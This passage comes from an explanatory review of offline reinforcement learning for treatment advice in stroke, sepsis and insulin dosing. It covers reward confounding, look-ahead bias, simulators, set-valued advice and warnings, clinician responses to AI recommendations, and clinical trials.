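One point on the Rankin scale corresponds to about 0.167 here, so even the gain of 0.0101 is only 0.06 of a point, equivalent to one patient in 16 improving by a single point. The small p-value makes this gain look more important than it is. That p-value comes from 15 training runs on overlapping groups of the same patients, so it mainly measures how consistent the runs were.

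In about 450 runs, the gain estimated from the training Q-values was 5 to 131 times higher than the FQE estimate. FQE may be wrong too, so these factors measure how much the two methods disagree, not the error in the Q-values. But a study that used only the Q-values could have reported a negligible gain as a large one.

Importance sampling could not settle the question because the effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total. It was this small even with only two decisions because the policy often recommended an anticoagulant without a statin, which only 2.5% of patients had received. The largest importance weight was about 10¹⁵.

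### How the reward can carry a patient's prognosis

Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. Suppose a patient with a mild stroke has a forecast of 1 on the Rankin scale and ends up at 1, while a patient with a severe stroke has a forecast of 4 and ends up at 3. If the rewards are based on the outcome alone, they are −0.17 and −0.50, so the mild patient's treatment looks better. If they are based on the difference from the forecast, they are 0 and +0.17, and the severe patient's treatment looks better. If the program doesn't fully separate treatment from severity, a policy can score well by recommending whatever patients with a good prognosis tended to receive.

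Subtracting a forecast made without regard to treatment can't change the true difference between two policies, a complication the paper does not discuss. The forecast is the same whatever the policy does, so subtracting it raises the value of every policy by the same amount. If the estimated gain changes, either one of the estimates is wrong or the program learned a different policy from the new reward. The subtraction is therefore a good way to detect a problem, but it does not identify the cause.

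At least three causes are possible. The networks may have fitted the strong effect of severity imperfectly. The forecasts also used information missing from the 421 features of the policy's state, such as the type of stroke, and doctors may have acted on that information. This would be ordinary confounding, entering the calculation through the reward. Finally, the new reward dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for an excellent recovery, so the two versions differed in more than the forecast.

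Rhee used a factorial design to separate the parts of the reward. Such a design varies two things independently, so that one can measure the effect of each while the other stays fixed. These are the reported results:

| | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for deterioration | +0.0069 | +0.0033 | −0.0036 |
| Penalty for deterioration | +0.0101 | −0.0065 | −0.0167 |
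| Penalty minus forecast risk of deterioration | not reported | +0.0025 | |

Subtracting the forecast outcome has a much larger effect when the reward includes the penalty. Rhee attributes this to severe strokes, which lead to both early deterioration and poor outcomes, so that each part of the reward strengthens the other's bias. The paper describes the design as comparing the penalty with and without its own forecast, but the average effect it reports (−0.0101) matches the first two rows, which compare having a penalty with having none.

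Confounding in the final outcome accounts for 218.6% of the change in the estimated gain from +0.0101 to +0.0025. The share exceeds 100% because subtracting the forecast outcome lowered the estimate past +0.0025 to −0.0065, significantly worse than the doctors. Adjusting the penalty then raised it to +0.0025, but this second step was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the original gain was unreliable, but the estimates vary too much to establish that the true gain is zero.

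A standard check for hidden confounding missed the problem. The E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome, as a risk ratio, to explain away a result. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which looks reassuring. But Rhee argues that E-values cannot detect confounding that enters through the reward. The calculation is also doubtful. It converts the gain divided by its standard error into a risk ratio, so a tiny effect gets a huge E-value if measured precisely enough. Under another assumption about the standard error, the E-value for the same gain is 302.

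Other methods gave similar but less complete results. In a simpler comparison of patients with and without statins, which used no reinforcement learning, subtracting the forecasts removed 75% of the apparent benefit. The rest was small but statistically significant. Subtracting the forecasts may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate. Correcting for that raises the result from +0.0033 to only +0.0045.

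The registry was poorly suited to finding a large improvement, because its hospitals already followed the guidelines closely and 98.3% of the recorded features were practically unchanged between the two decisions, which left little for a sequential method to exploit. The analysis also had to exclude patients without a three-month outcome, who had more severe strokes on average. Rhee proposes a six-step checklist that includes FQE, effective sample size and an adjusted reward, but derived it from this one registry and has not tested it elsewhere. Rhee applied the checklist to three well-known studies, including the AI Clinician, and found that none had reported FQE.

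### When the clock in the data is wrong

All these methods assume that the records put measurements and treatments in the right order. Hospital staff record events at irregular times, but 43 of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed placed these events into regular time steps.

Suppose one step runs from 8:00 to 12:00. A patient's blood pressure drops at 9:00, the doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:10, and the pressure recovers by 11:00. If the state averages all measurements in the step, it includes the recovery that the drug produced, which the doctor couldn't have known about when choosing the treatment. *Off by a beat* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines this error, called look-ahead bias, and Frost and colleagues cite the paper for the risk of combining measurements and treatments from the same window.

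The recommended remedy is to pair each treatment with measurements from the window before it, as Sun and Tang did, but this can reverse cause and effect. The vasopressor then appears to have been given in response to the normal pressure between 4:00 and 8:00, and to have caused the drop at 9:00. A program could wrongly infer that vasopressors lower blood pressure, and a warning system could flag them for that reason.

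Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens, using intensive-care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. When a glucose measurement and the insulin change that followed it fell within the same window, the remedy reversed their order in more than 70% of cases. Longer windows made this more common. They also averaged away episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

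A trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes tested whether this harms the learned policies. It used the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies of treatments for this disease. A program standing in for a competent clinician adjusted insulin at irregular times. Three algorithms then learned from four versions of its records: unprocessed, filled in so that there was a decision every 10 minutes, grouped into 2-hour steps, and grouped into 4-hour steps.

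CQL and implicit Q-learning improved on the simulated clinician when they learned from the unprocessed records. With 4-hour steps, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than with unprocessed records. FQE was reasonably accurate on unprocessed data, but it did not reveal the problem on the 2-hour and 4-hour data. There it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved, because it learned from the same distorted records.

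This weakens Sun and Tang's evidence that 1-hour and 2-hour steps do best. They had to judge every policy on records grouped into steps, with the kind of test that failed in the diabetes trial. The differences were also small compared with their confidence intervals.

The simulated trial may exaggerate the harm for sepsis. Its decision times were random, whereas doctors check sooner on patients who are getting worse, and the simulator's description of a patient is simpler than a hospital record. Even so, the remedy Frost and colleagues propose takes little work. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) had already described how to adapt most value-based offline methods to decisions at irregular times. The main change is to discount the next state's value by γ^τ, where τ is the time until the next decision.

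### What simulators can add

In a simulator, researchers can give the same patient two different treatments and compare the results, which is impossible with hospital records. They also know a policy's true value, so they can check evaluation methods against it, as Frost and colleagues did with FQE.

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built such a simulator for sepsis from MIMIC-III. It combines equations based on physiology with a neural network that learns what the equations miss. It predicts six measurements after any interval and for any doses of three treatments. Each of the 770 simulated patients has a separate model, fitted to one real patient's record.

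Wang and colleagues compared policies trained for one patient, for a group of similar patients and for everyone. On 70 test patients with fixed decision times, the average organ-failure score (SOFA, where lower is better) was 6.4 for the individual policies, 7.2 for the group policies and 8.0 for the policy trained for everyone. Each individual policy was trained and tested on the same simulated patient, an unfair advantage that Wang and colleagues acknowledge by calling these policies an oracle. A hospital could not train a policy this way for a patient who has just arrived.

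In the simulator, when the group policies could choose the time of the next decision, the organ-failure score improved slightly, from 7.23 to 7.16, but the share of time with a safe lactate level fell from 91% to 88%. This decline would not have been visible from the organ-failure score alone. In a further test, three offline algorithms learned from data that a good policy had generated. The closest of them reached a final score of 5.8, which was worse than the original policy's 5.2, and nobody could have known this from hospital records alone.

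A simulator fitted to records cannot supply evidence that the records lack. Each patient received one course of treatment, so the simulated response to any other dose comes from the equations and extrapolation. If doctors acted on signs that nobody recorded, the simulator can learn false treatment effects, as any other method can. Its predictions were also rough. For one test patient, the normalized error was 0.31 with a model already fitted to that patient's whole record and 0.85 with the model shared by all patients. On the usual definition, always predicting the average would score 1. Failure in such a simulator is a reason to doubt a policy, but success is weak evidence that the policy would help real patients.

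### Testing sets and warnings

A set of acceptable treatments can be easier to test than a single recommendation. Suppose doctors who see a set choose from it in their usual proportions. A patient's record can then be used in the test if every treatment the patient received was in the set offered at that point. If 90% of treatment decisions fall within the set, 15% of patients remain after 18 decisions, or about 3,100 of the 20,940 in the sepsis study. If the policy instead recommends a single dose that doctors give 40% of the time, no patients remain after 18 decisions.

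However, this tests only the assumed pattern of choices. Testing the margin would require evaluating a policy that always picks the worst treatment in each set. Hardly any records would match such a policy, because it allows only one treatment at each decision, often an unusual one. Testing the guarantee therefore takes far more records than supporting a claim about ordinary use of the sets.

A warning is easier still to check as a prediction, because no weights are involved and every test patient counts fully, as in the dead-end study. Whether avoiding the flagged treatment would have helped is a causal question, and answering it requires estimating how patients would do under usual care with the flagged treatments removed. Since flags are rare, most weights for that policy would be close to 1 and the effective sample size would be large. The estimate would then be precise, but it would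 still be biased if doctors gave the flagged treatment to patients who were sicker in ways that nobody recorded.

In the stroke registry, for example, patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots) who received an anticoagulant had about one percentage point more recurrences than those who did not, even after statistical adjustment (p = 0.019). Guidelines recommend anticoagulants for these patients. Rhee attributes the result to the more severe strokes of those treated and to a small comparison group of 527 patients, and warns against concluding that the drug caused harm. A warning system trained on these records might well flag anticoagulants. The flag would look correct as a prediction, but following it could cause strokes that the drug would have prevented.

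## How clinicians use the advice

Patients receive whatever treatment the doctor chooses after seeing the advice. Zhao calls the result a joint human–AI policy and argues that researchers should evaluate it. A retrospective estimate for the program's policy alone describes what would happen if doctors always complied, but in experiments on sepsis they usually did not.

### Following, ignoring and negotiating

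In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients on a screen, in some cases with advice from a version of the AI Clinician retrained on MIMIC-IV. The study used moments when this advice differed from what most clinicians had done. Participants chose the recommended treatment for both fluid and vasopressor about 42% of the time when they saw the advice, compared with 33% when they did not. With 24 decisions per condition, the difference is about two decisions.

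Seven of the clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Two accepted at least part of it every time, and three either accepted all of it or rejected it. The other twelve negotiated by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing the amount, or postponing one of the two.

When a program assigns values to combinations of doses, a doctor who compromises between its recommendation and their own plan may choose a treatment that is worse than either. Suppose the program estimates 80% survival with a little fluid and a vasopressor, 77% with a lot of fluid alone and 65% with a little fluid alone. It recommends the first. A doctor who had planned the second might compromise by reducing the fluid and leaving out the vasopressor, which is the option with the lowest estimated survival. The doctor could not tell this from a single recommendation, but a set of acceptable treatments with a 5% margin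 would include the first two options and exclude the compromise.

The clinicians also objected to the task's design. The third fluid level in this version was 75 mL over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". Several would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours, because they normally give fluid and check the response within an hour or two. Eleven said they would first gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether blood pressure would respond to fluid, but the program had no access to such tests.

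Explanations led doctors to rate the advice more highly but not to follow it more. In the same study, a chart of the measurements behind a recommendation raised its usefulness rating by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, but agreement stayed the same. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found much the same with 86 intensive-care doctors, who each prescribed for 16 patients. Seeing the AI's dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL per hour compared with doctors who saw no advice. With an explanation added, the shift was 85 mL per hour. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether they followed the advice. The experiment measured only how far prescriptions moved, so it is unknown whether the new doses were better.

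### Catching unsafe advice

If doctors reliably rejected dangerous recommendations, a program's mistakes would matter less. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors do so, using a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians saw six patients and received unsafe advice for two of them. The researchers wrote all the advice themselves and made the unsafe doses extreme, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

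The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, letting through about 13 of 76. The 92% in the paper's abstract also counts physicians who only asked for a senior or second opinion. Counting them may be fair on a well-staffed ward, but less so where no senior colleague is available. When the nurse argued for the unsafe dose, two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

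Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. If only one recommendation in 20 were unsafe and physicians stopped safe and unsafe advice at the same rates as in the experiment, about seven in eight of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping safe advice does little harm if the physician's own plan is just as good, but it would cancel much of the benefit of a program that was better than physicians.

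Errors from offline learning may be harder to spot than these. For example, if confounding leads a program to recommend too little vasopressor, the dose looks ordinary.

Explanations did not seem to help physicians find the errors either. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the 19 physicians from this simulation whose eye movements the equipment could track. These physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but 19 physicians are too few to show whether this difference is real.

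### One recommendation, several options or a warning

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of the three forms of advice. The study randomly assigned 228 American critical care physicians to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician decided on four to six difficult cases adapted from real patients, with no advice on one of them. A panel of five specialists, who did not see the AI's output, had rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). A decision counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case.

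| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice differed significantly from having none. The single recommendation came closest, with 1.69 times the odds of an optimal decision (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect an odds ratio of 1.8, so they could easily have missed a real benefit of this size. The single recommendation did significantly better than advice on which options to avoid, but while the difference was clear in the share of optimal decisions (p = 0.002), it was barely significant in the preregistered analysis of the full seven-point ratings (p = 0.049).

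Surprisingly, physicians did best with advice that was usually wrong. Sivaraman and colleagues found that many moved towards the recommendation without adopting it. They classed a treatment as adjacent if it matched the advice on either fluid or vasopressor and was one step away on the other. When the recommendation was poor, the share of adjacent choices rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though the rise was not quite statistically significant. These adjacent choices were optimal far more often than choices further from the advice. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think again about the patient.

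This encouraging interpretation depends on where the good treatments happened to lie. If the best treatment is one step from a bad recommendation, a physician who moves partway towards the recommendation can end up choosing the best treatment. In other cases, moving partway could take a physician from a good plan to a mediocre one. Six cases are too few to show which is more common. Physicians also chose the exact recommended treatment more often with advice (26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without it), and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations.

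The study is only an indirect test of the methods for sets and warnings, because its program did not use reinforcement learning. The program found the 100 most similar patients in the records, grouped them by which of 12 treatments they had received next, and ranked the treatments by the share of patients who died in hospital. It set no margin to limit the harm from a bad choice among the options to consider, and its options to avoid were the worst-ranked treatments, whether or not they led to a dead-end. The panel's ratings are also a substitute for patient outcomes, and the specialists had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments because their individual ratings were too far apart.

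### What each form asks of the doctor

A single recommendation gives the doctor one proposal to compare with their own plan. The comparison takes little effort, which may be why this format prompted the most rethinking. The advice is also easy to defer to or dismiss on first impression. A doctor can't tell from the recommendation alone whether the second-best treatment was nearly as good or much worse.

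A doctor given a set of treatments still has to choose among them, using information the program lacks. Physicians found this hard. One who was shown options to consider wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". In the earlier study, clinicians rated cases with five ranked options about one point harder on a seven-point scale than cases with no advice, though the five options always came last, so the order may have contributed. For some of the sickest patients, Tang and colleagues found sets that offered either high doses of both treatments or neither treatment. These sets would be at least as confusing unless the screen showed why both options were included.

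Doctors may also choose something outside the set. Physicians shown options to consider picked one of them 38.5% of the time, and 57.2% of the time when the advice was good. The worst-case guarantee for a set-valued policy covers only patients whose doctors stay within the set at every decision. If doctors did so 57.2% of the time, the guarantee would cover about one patient in ten after four decisions. The physicians were given deliberately hard cases, so doctors would probably stay within a good set more often in routine ones, but the guarantee is useful only if they nearly always do.

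Sets worked much better in the wildfire game of Straitouri and colleagues, perhaps because the advice was better. The program in that game played much better than an unaided person. In the sepsis cases, the program's recommendation was optimal less often than the unaided physicians' choices, so a list built from the same estimates could do little to help them.

A warning leaves the doctor to find a treatment, and 23 of the physicians shown options to avoid wrote that they would rather know what to do. A warning can also help only if the doctor would otherwise make the mistake. When the warnings were sound, physicians chose the listed treatments only 5.2% of the time without advice and 5.0% of the time with the warnings. In this experiment, warnings had a clear effect only when they wrongly covered a good treatment, reducing the share from 15.5% to 4.1%.

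Dead-end warnings might work better, because they would appear only when the estimated risk crosses a threshold, and Fatemi and colleagues found that doctors had given many of the flagged treatments. Two participants suggested showing the options to avoid only after the doctor has made an initial decision. A hospital could go further and display a warning only when a doctor orders a flagged treatment, so doctors would no longer see warnings, even correct ones, about treatments nobody was considering.

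Too many false alarms can teach doctors to ignore the true ones. Zhao lists this alert fatigue among the harms that even an accurate model can cause. In the original dead-end study, about 0.5% of survivors' treatments had a red flag at any given time. At that rate, a unit with 20 sepsis patients and one decision per patient every four hours would see about four false flags a week, which seems tolerable. The most cautious version of the later distributional method flagged four in five survivors at least once, and few doctors would keep responding to so many alarms. None of these experiments could measure alert fatigue, since each physician in the three-way comparison saw advice on at most five cases.

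### Trials with patients

The closest thing to a clinical test of treatment advice from reinforcement learning is a trial of insulin dosing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a program on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. It learned partly by planning with a model of how glucose responds and partly by imitating doctors, which kept its doses within a normal range. In the trial, 16 patients received doses based on its advice for five days, and doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last day, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

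The trial had no control group. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, so their glucose would probably have improved with ordinary care too. The trial shows that doctors were willing to use the program and that nothing went badly wrong in the 16 patients.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that did have a control group. It randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses set by an AI system or by senior specialists. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The difference of 2.7 percentage points is about 40 minutes a day, and its confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 8.0. The system met the trial's standard for being no worse than the specialists, which allowed a shortfall of up to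 6 points. However, the system is described only as AI-based, with no mention of reinforcement learning, so the trial cannot count as a test of that method.

Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations. With so few rejections, the trial was close to a test of the program acting alone, and it provides little evidence about whether doctors would catch its mistakes. Agreement was much lower in the sepsis study, at 42%. Insulin doses are easier to accept because doctors can see the effect on glucose within hours and correct the next dose. The sepsis study also selected cases where the program disagreed with usual practice.

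Other work on insulin has not reached a trial. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained a model on the records of 5,228 patients and tested the resulting policy on 649 patients from an external dataset. Senior clinicians' doses were no better than the model's on safety and acceptability. The study compared doses but did not use the model to treat patients.

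Programs that advise patients directly are easier to test. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a large randomised trial of such a program for physical activity. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* describes a pilot of personalised pelvic floor training. The researchers rewarded that program for completed exercises and steady adherence, but left symptoms out of the reward and evaluated them separately afterwards. Neither study involves a clinician choosing a drug or a dose.

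No known trial, including these, has tested a set-valued policy or a dead-end warning in patients, partly because such a trial would need so many of them. A continuous glucose monitor gives a precise result within five days, so 149 patients were enough. In sepsis the outcome that matters is death. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in mortality from 13.8% to 11.8%, a trial would need about 4,400 patients in each group. Comparing a set with a single recommendation would take more, because the difference is likely to be smaller. Detecting a drop of one percentage point would take about 18,000 patients per group.

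### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the work that separates a good retrospective score from a trusted intervention into six rungs. The sepsis research described so far has run into difficulties that belong to every one of them:

| Rung | What researchers have to establish | A difficulty in sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The states, actions and rewards match the real decision | Fluid levels that doctors would never order |
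| Identification | The records can support the comparison | Doctors act on how ill a patient looks, which nobody records |
| Estimation | The policy improves expected outcomes | An estimate with an effective sample size of two patients |
| Stress testing | The result holds for subgroups and under plausible changes | A program that beats doctors on average but not in complex cases |
| Prospective study | The advice helps in actual use | Doctors who accept half of a recommendation |
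| Lifecycle | The benefit lasts after deployment | Deaths that follow a warning and then seem to confirm it |

The higher levels of evaluation depend on the lower ones and do not replace them. If a policy's reward leaves out something patients care about, a trial will not necessarily reveal the omission, because it may measure the same incomplete outcome.

The difficulty listed under stress testing comes from Sivaraman and colleagues. Before their experiment, they estimated the value of their program's policy for 6,928 patients and found it significantly better than the clinicians' own. The advantage disappeared for patients who had abnormal results in several organ systems or for whom the program rated widely differing treatments as plausible, which an average over all patients would not have shown. Doctors may want advice most for these patients.

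Zhao recommends testing in stages, starting with replayed records and simulation, then validation at other hospitals, then silent deployment, in which the program runs on current patients but nobody acts on its output. For a set-valued policy, a silent run would show how often the set contains more than one treatment and how often doctors already choose from it. For a warning system, it would show the number of alarms per shift. It would also reveal practical faults, such as laboratory results that arrive too late to use. Some doctors would then see the advice, ideally in a controlled trial that records how the screen presented it, how quickly they responded and when they overrode it.

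Wang and colleagues followed much of this path with their insulin program. They compared its doses with those of 15 physicians on past cases, had experts judge its plans for patients at another hospital, and then asked specialists to assess its advice at the bedside for 20 patients. The specialists found about 70% of the plans acceptable at first, and adopted 77.5% at a second review at least two weeks later. Wang and colleagues then ran the 16-patient trial, but they have not compared the program with ordinary care in a randomised trial.

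After deployment, the advice shapes the records that the next version will learn from. If doctors adopt 98.9% of recommendations, as they did in the randomised insulin trial, new records will contain almost nothing about the alternatives, and coverage will shrink. Recommending a set of acceptable treatments leaves more variety in the records, provided that doctors choose differently from one another. But if every doctor obeys a warning against a treatment, no patient will receive it, and later records will contain no evidence that could correct a mistaken warning.
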